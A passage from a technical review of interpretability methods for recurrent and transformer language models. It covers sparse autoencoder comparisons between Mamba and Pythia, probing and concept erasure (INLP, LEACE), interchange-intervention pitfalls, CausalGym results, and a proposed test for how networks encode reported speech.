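These models have thousands of heads, and only a few parts are involved. Those parts move information, so the result does not show that one unit stores the answer the way unit 776 stores a plural. When Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention, its MMLU score fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent. A feature missing from the recurrent state of such a hybrid model may still be available through attention, so researchers need to look in both places.

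### Sparse features in Mamba and a transformer

A single unit in a large model often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a unit polysemantic. One explanation is that the model represents more features than it has units, so the features have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list:

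$$x \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each entry $d_i$ is a direction, and $a_i$ is how strongly it is present. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most of the $a_i$ at zero, for example with the same L1 penalty used to find the sentiment unit. Researchers hope that each entry will correspond to one recognisable feature, even if no single unit does.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m, a small transformer. They extracted 12,288 features from the middle of Mamba and took 32,768 from an existing autoencoder for the middle of Pythia. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded where each feature was active. For each Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature with the largest overlap, measured as the number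 of tokens where both were active divided by the number where at least one was.

Nagaraj and colleagues report that 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features are strongly aligned with a feature in Pythia, and take this as preliminary evidence that the two architectures learn nearly the same concepts. The overlaps between features are too low to support so strong a claim. They ranged from 0.23 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nagaraj and colleagues counted features as aligned if their overlap was above 0.35, a threshold they chose after seeing this range. Even the best-matched pair were active together on fewer than half of the tokens where either was active.

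An overlap of 0.35 is more impressive when the features are rarely active, because two unrelated features that are each active on a share $p$ of the tokens have an expected overlap of $p/(2-p)$.

| Share of tokens on which each feature is active | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.005 |
| 10 per cent | 0.05 |
| 30 per cent | 0.18 |
| 52 per cent | 0.35 |
| 58 per cent | 0.41 |

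An overlap of 0.35 would be strong evidence of a match for features that are active on 1 per cent of tokens, but no evidence for features active on half of all tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues give neither the activity rates nor a chance baseline, though they acknowledge that the thresholds only describe their data and that random pairs would provide a better standard. Choosing the best of 32,768 candidates also raises the overlap score. The narrow range of scores is another reason for caution, because features as different as a topic and a punctuation mark would not normally match their counterparts equally well.

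*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared the same two families of models earlier. According to Nagaraj and colleagues, that study also found broad alignment, but measured it by the correlation between the strengths of two features. This measure is safer because unrelated features have an expected correlation of zero, however often they are active. The general conclusion that Mamba and Pythia share many features is therefore better supported than the figure of 99.98 per cent.

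Nagaraj and colleagues also suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated details of "rigid syntax". Their main example is a Mamba feature that responds to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish title. Its closest match in Pythia responds to line breaks after times in tables. This is one pair of features, with three examples each, and the examples concern formatting more than grammar. Mamba's features also came from a shorter list, which alone could produce such mixtures. Above all, both sets of features came from the residual stream, so the comparison cannot show what the recurrent state holds.

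### Sparse features in the recurrent state

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, applied sparse autoencoders to the recurrent state itself. The main model was a small Qwen3.5, which contains Gated DeltaNet layers. At each token, such a layer adds a matrix to its state, the product of one key vector and one content vector. Ordinary sparse autoencoders work with vectors, so Young built one whose dictionary entries are products of the same kind. An entry can then replace the matrix the layer would otherwise add.

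At each position where an entry was active, Young replaced the model's own write with the entry and let the model continue. At 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions, the resulting next-word probabilities were closer to the original ones than those produced by deleting the write. The figure for a Mamba-2 model was 88.1 per cent.

Some entries have readable patterns. One is active at punctuation that separates list items, next to the numerals, and another is active on parts of names that the text has just introduced. The list entry is the closest thing in these models to the quotation unit, which holds a value between two places in the text. But the list entry marks a single place, and Young does not report that it tracks whether a list or quotation is still open.

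To test whether such entries could change a text, Young strengthened those that were more active at sentence boundaries while a larger Qwen model wrote. The number of line breaks per 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2, while strengthening random entries at twice the dose raised it to 19.0. Young chose the best dose after seeing the results, but the effect survived a correction for the four doses tried. A larger dose reduced the count less, to 13.4. A similar attempt with entries for proper nouns, in another layer, had no effect on how many capitalised words the model wrote.

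Other results limit how far we can treat these entries as the model's own features. When Young trained the autoencoder again from a different starting point, fewer than 1 per cent of the entries matched. In one layer of the larger Qwen model, replacing a write beat deleting it only 48 per cent of the time, although the autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately there. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct a state accurately without finding the pieces the model builds it from.

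### The missing work on grammar

A search of preprints found no study that probes or edits the states of Mamba, RWKV or xLSTM to study subject–verb agreement, parse depth or quotation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, lists how recurrent states store and update information as one of the questions that earlier work on transformers had not addressed.

The closest result is negative. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) trained probes on Mamba-130m to judge whether sentences were grammatically acceptable. They scored the probes with a correlation that is 0 for a useless classifier and 1 for a perfect one.

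| What the probe received | Score for acceptability |
|---|---|
| Mamba's final recurrent state | 0.000 |
| Mamba's outputs, averaged over all tokens | 0.253 |
| RoBERTa's outputs (a transformer), averaged over all tokens | 0.475 |

The probe on the recurrent state classified all 1,043 test sentences as acceptable, including the 322 that were not. Wagh and Singh's explanation is that the states all point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, so the probe receives almost the same input for every sentence.

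That cannot be the whole explanation. A probe on the same kind of vector classified the sentiment of film-review sentences with 79.0 per cent accuracy, so the small differences between states must contain usable information. The way Wagh and Singh prepared the state may matter more. They averaged the 16 numbers in each channel, which amounts to reading every channel with the same fixed query. If a channel stores a feature as 1 in one place and −1 in another, averaging cancels it out, although the model's own query $C_t$ could still read it. Acceptability also covers many kinds of error, so failure to classify it, even in a fair test, would not rule out a clear code for grammatical number.

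There are better tools for studying agreement. *LaTIM* (2025) splits the computation of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 into contributions from individual tokens, much as Jumelet and colleagues did for pronouns in an LSTM, so it could trace the choice of "are" back to "keys". Mamba's linear update would also make the effect of swapping states between sentences unusually easy to interpret. An experimenter could run Mamba on "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet", swap the states one layer at a time, and calculate how much of each swap's effect should remain at the verb.

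Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, have already run a broad test of this kind on seven transformers, covering 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they found the 1 per cent of residual-stream units that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, set those units to zero, and tested the model on new sentence pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points for random units, but the average drop varied between models from 0.76 to 20.91 points. Different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement, shared more units with one another than with other phenomena.

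In GPT-2 XL, 1 per cent of the units is 768. In the Wikipedia LSTM, removing unit 776 alone reduced accuracy on the hardest plural sentences to about chance. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, since the transformer study removed units from the residual stream and included many easier sentences. Nobody has established whether Mamba, which has both a residual stream and a recurrent state, stores grammatical number in a few places, as the LSTM does, or spreads it over hundreds.

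## What probes, ablations and swaps can establish

Reading a feature from a network and removing it test different claims, so the results can seem to disagree even when both are right. Wang and Reid could read intermediate answers from Mamba-2's recurrent state, yet the model still gave every answer after they removed the directions they had read.

### What a picture or a probe shows

A coloured passage shows that a unit's activity matched a feature in that passage. This is weaker evidence the more units the researcher searched. Suppose a passage has ten stretches, alternately inside and outside quotations, and each unit is on or off at random in each stretch. Each unit then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten, so a layer of 4,096 units would contain about four perfect matches by luck. Real units do not switch at random, but the calculation shows why a researcher should choose the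 unit on one text and count its errors on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions earlier work in which the examples that activated a neuron most strongly suggested different meanings in different datasets.

Failing to find a readable unit shows even less, since two units can jointly carry a feature that neither shows alone.

A successful probe shows that the state contains the feature in a form the probe can decode, but not that the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the transformer BERT uses information that probes can decode. A linear probe on the final layer recognised the beginnings of phrases with 85.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.3 per cent for always choosing the more common answer. When they removed this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose slightly,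 from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent.

BERT's input in that test included the word it had to predict, so it had little need for grammar. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases begin lowered the score by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. Removing this information from some middle layers had a larger effect. The result therefore concerns what the model's last step needs, and phrase boundaries may well affect earlier steps.

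A failed probe rules out only the kind of encoding that the probe can detect. For example, the small GRUs studied by Csordás and colleagues stored whole sequences that a linear probe could not recover.

### Zeroing a unit

If zeroing a unit damages a prediction, the network depended on that unit in some way, but the unit need not store the feature that the prediction requires. In the Wikipedia LSTM, for example, zeroing a unit that controls the gates of the number units could disrupt agreement even if that unit carried no information about number.

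Zero may also be a value that the unit never takes. In the hand-built quotation toggle, −1 means outside a quotation and +1 means inside. If an experimenter sets the unit to zero, the next quotation mark sets it to tanh(0), which is also zero, so it stays there. The network would then misplace its closing marks because it was in a state that no text produces. Using the unit's average value instead does not always help, since the average of −1 and +1 is also zero.

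A negative result from removing a unit is hard to interpret because other units may carry the same information. In the Italian agreement networks, for instance, removing one unit never reduced accuracy to chance. Makelov and colleagues also cite evidence that normally inactive components of large models can take over when an experimenter removes another component. Testing every pair of units in a 1,300-unit network would take 844,350 experiments, so researchers need another way to choose which units to remove.

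### Erasing what a probe finds

One way to choose which directions to ablate is to train a probe. Iterative nullspace projection, which Elazar and colleagues used, trains a linear classifier for the feature and then ablates the direction given by the classifier's weights. A second classifier may still find the feature along another direction, so the procedure repeats these steps until a new classifier does no better than always choosing the most common label. If the network's predictions then get worse, it probably used something that the procedure removed.

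The number of removed directions can become very large. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the version in which BERT could see the word. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly.

| Feature | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction without the feature | Word prediction without random directions |
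|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase beginnings | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Type of dependency link | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The 12-class result is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, because removing the same number of random directions did far less damage. The result for dependency links is much weaker evidence, because removing 738 of 768 directions ruins the vector almost regardless of which ones are removed.

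Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to remove less. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when the average state is the same for every value of the feature. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal, and LEACE does this with the smallest possible mean squared change to the states:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

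Here $\mu$ is the average state. The matrix $W$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions. $P$ then picks out the part that correlates with the feature, $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result.

Belrose and colleagues give an example with two units. The first, $x_1$, is 1 or −1 and is independent of the feature $z$, which is also 1 or −1. The second is $x_2 = x_1 + z$.

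| Feature $z$ | State | Second unit set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The average state is (0, 1) when the feature is 1 and (0, −1) when it is −1. Here the LEACE formula replaces $x_2$ with $x_1$. LEACE and setting the second unit to zero both make the two averages equal, but zeroing changes the states by a mean squared distance of 2 and LEACE by only 1, because LEACE keeps the part of the second unit that the first one predicts.

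*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a feature with two values. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of the iterative method removed 360. The layer where removal did the most damage also changed, from layer 6 with the iterative method to layer 11 with LEACE.

The main objection to any erasure method is that it also damages correlated features. Suppose clauses reporting speech contain "would" more often than other clauses. Equalizing the average states of the two kinds of clause then also removes some of the information about "would". If predictions get worse, the network may have been using that information rather than whether the clause reports speech.

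Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. With 12 parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3 per cent, above the original 94.1 because the retraining itself helps. With dependency links it reached only 73.8 per cent, so the removal must have destroyed more than the labels. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes another method, SPLINCE, which erases a feature while preserving the covariance between the states and the main task's label. This protects useful correlated information but could also hide some of the effect an experimenter wants to measure.

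If erasure has no effect, the network may still use a non-linear version of the feature. For example, when two units have the same sign for "yes" and opposite signs for "no", the average activations for "yes" and "no" are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. Later computation can also restore what the experimenter removed. After Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. An LSTM can restore a feature especially easily, because information left in the cell state can return to the hidden state at the next step. To prevent this, an experimenter would have to erase the feature from both vectors at every step.

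### Swaps that create their own effect

A swap takes the new value from another sentence, so there is no need to choose an artificial one. It also tests a more specific claim. If part of the state stores the subject's number, moving a plural value into a singular sentence should make the network predict a plural verb without changing its other predictions.

However, the combination of the new part and the old remainder may never occur in a normal run. Makelov and colleagues show what can go wrong with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three units:

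$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The output is twice the second unit plus the third, and it ignores the first. In normal runs the second unit is always zero, so the third carries the number. Suppose the network has read 1, which gives the state (1, 0, 1), and an experimenter swaps in part of the state from a run on 5, which is (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. But swapping the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap changes the output by moving half of the difference between the runs' first units into the second unit, which the network doesn't normally use.

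The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 Small. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction so that swapping activations along it would change which of two names the model repeated. In one layer's feedforward units, this swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, while swapping all the units in that layer increased it by 8 per cent. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction learned in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test.

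Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions because, in their view, distributed codes normally include variation that has no effect on later layers. They also show that the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the correct answer, fails the test. After removing the part that has no effect on the output, a swap along that unit gives 1.8 instead of 5 if the remaining direction keeps its shortened length. Rescaling the direction to length one brings the result back to 5, but the same procedure also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction. With or without rescaling, the test does not distinguish the two directions in this example.

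A better check is to compare swapping one direction with swapping all the units it lies in. In the toy network, swapping both the first and second units changes the state to (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Since swapping the two units together has no effect, the effect of swapping one direction within them must come from replacing only part of their activity.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) generalize this comparison in *Whose Effect Is It?* by proving that, for small changes, the effects of changing perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of changing the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. For example, suppose the output is the sum of the state's two coordinates, and a swap changes the state by (1, 0). Swapping the whole state changes the output by 1. Swapping only the component along the direction halfway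 between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, and the remaining component contributes −0.207. The larger effect does not mean that this direction isolates the feature better.

Distributed alignment search often selects directions whose swap affects the output more than changing the whole input would, because training usually rewards a swap for making the new answer more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of this excess disappeared across fourteen models when they trained the swap to match the effect of changing the whole input.

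A failed swap is ambiguous for the same reasons as a failed ablation. The experimenter may have chosen the wrong place or the wrong form of code, or another copy of the feature may have preserved the old answer.

### Why "simple" needs a definition in advance

An experimenter who suspects a non-linear code could replace the rotation in distributed alignment search with a more flexible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can make the test meaningless. If the map can be any invertible function, practically any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every input leaves a distinct state in each layer and that each layer can produce every output.

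The first of these assumptions explains most of the result. If each input produces a unique state, that state identifies the input, so a flexible enough map can compute any variable from it. The map then does the computation the experimenter meant to find in the network.

Sutter and colleagues found this in practice with a task in which a language model must complete a sentence by choosing the correct one of two names. Their non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy in swaps on untrained transformers with random weights. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only on trained transformers. The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. But the experiment shows that success on held-out sentences does not rule out the problem.

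The experimenter has to decide what counts as a simple code before looking at the results. Otherwise, they could try one unit, then ten directions, then a small neural network, and would eventually find a "representation" of almost anything. A non-linear hypothesis can still be fair if it is specific, like the magnitude formula of Csordás and colleagues.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case at the time of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear code for a variable that affects its output. This is a reason to try linear codes first, though most of the available tools would have missed a non-linear one.

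### CausalGym

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, made it possible to compare such methods on grammar. They assembled 29 tasks from minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one feature. One pair is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". For each pair they swapped one direction of a model's state and measured

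$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} \cdot \frac{p^{*}(y_s)}{p^{*}(y_b)}\right)$$

Here $y_b$ is the correct continuation of the sentence the model is reading, $y_s$ is the correct continuation of the other sentence, and $p$ and $p^{*}$ are probabilities before and after the swap. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect, and a score of 3 means it multiplied the odds of $y_s$ over $y_b$ by about 20.

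They also adapted control tasks by replacing the expected words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" for singular and "give" for plural. They then subtracted the effect on the arbitrary words from the effect on the expected ones. The table gives the results for the largest model, Pythia-6.9B.

| How the method chose the direction | Effect on real words | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
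| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Distributed alignment search had by far the largest effect, but it could also make the model produce arbitrary words. After the subtraction, the direction from an ordinary probe did better than distributed alignment search. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that, on these tasks, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. The probe result is encouraging because the probe was trained only on the states, not to maximise the effect.

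The original experiments cover only Pythia transformers, and Tanyel and Ayvaz's fourteen models are also transformers. But the method doesn't depend on attention, so an experimenter could apply it to an LSTM by swapping a direction of the hidden and cell states instead of the residual stream.

### A test for reported speech

Reported speech would make a good test because it resembles quotation but has no quotation marks. In "The guard said that the train was ready", only the wording shows that "the train was ready" is what someone said. This often affects the next sentence. If it begins "He also", a verb of speech such as "warned" is likely to follow, but if the guard had "ensured" that the train was ready, an action such as "locked" would be more likely.

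| Text | Reports speech? | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The guard said that the train was ready. He also | yes | training and testing |
| The guard ensured that the train was ready. He also | no | training and testing |
| According to the guard, the train was ready. He also | yes | testing only |
| The guard, who had said nothing, ensured that the train was ready. He also | no | testing only |

The score would be the log odds of a list of speech verbs against a list of action verbs, excluding any verb already in the text. The last row would show whether the network only retains the word "said".

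The experimenter would swap states after "ready". The first two texts are identical from "that" onwards, so their earlier difference can affect the prediction only through the recurrent state. Swapping the complete hidden and cell states of every layer must therefore have exactly the same effect as changing "ensured" to "said". This effect is a precise upper reference for smaller swaps, and is harder to obtain in a single position of a transformer. If the score hardly changes, the network does not use the feature for this prediction, and there is no effect to trace to a smaller part of the state.

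Otherwise, the experimenter would next measure how much of the state is necessary by training linear probes on the best 1, 2, 4, 8 and more units, and then on subspaces of the same sizes, testing each probe on verbs that did not occur in training. Control labels would assign "yes" or "no" to each main verb at random.

The experimenter would then run the swaps and removals on the same units and subspaces. Their directions should come from the probes or from the difference between class averages, not from training that rewards a larger effect. The removals should cover every step from the main verb onwards, and the experimenter should check whether agreement and other unrelated predictions get worse.

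Random subspaces of the same size provide a baseline for a chosen subspace. The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the whole effect, so a random subspace should on average account for the same share of the effect as its share of the dimensions. The Wikipedia LSTM has 2,600 numbers in its hidden and cell states, so ten random directions should account for about 0.4 per cent. If ten chosen directions account for 80 per cent, chance is not a plausible explanation.

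Testing on new constructions and new networks matters because networks that perform identically can follow different rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to recognise balanced brackets, using only strings on which counting the brackets and checking their nesting give the same answer. All reached at least 99 per cent accuracy. On strings such as `))((`, where the rules disagree, some models followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few used only the first symbol. The effects of ablations on familiar strings were also only weakly related to their effects on the new ones.

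The experimenter should therefore train at least ten LSTMs from different starting weights, and also run the swaps on untrained copies as a control. The limits in the next table are examples. Fixing the limits before the experiment matters more than their exact values.

| Result in most of the networks, including on new constructions | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Swapping one unit gives at least 80 per cent of the whole-state effect, and removing it damages the prediction | one-unit code |
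| No single unit does this, but a fixed subspace of at most ten dimensions does | small linear code |
| Only a much larger linear subspace does this | linear code, but not a simple one |
| Linear swaps fail, while a specific non-linear edit works in trained networks but not in untrained ones | non-linear code |
| The whole-state swap has no effect, and no probe beats its controls | no sign of the feature |
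| The whole-state swap has no effect, but a probe succeeds on new verbs and constructions | information that this prediction does not use |

The question would remain open if swapping the whole state changed the verb but every smaller swap failed. The network would have to retain some relevant difference between the two texts, but its form would still be unknown. To tell a failure of the method from a non-linear code, the experimenter could run the same linear search for the subject's number in the same networks. If that search recovers units like 776 and 988, its failure on reported speech is much stronger evidence of a non-linear code.
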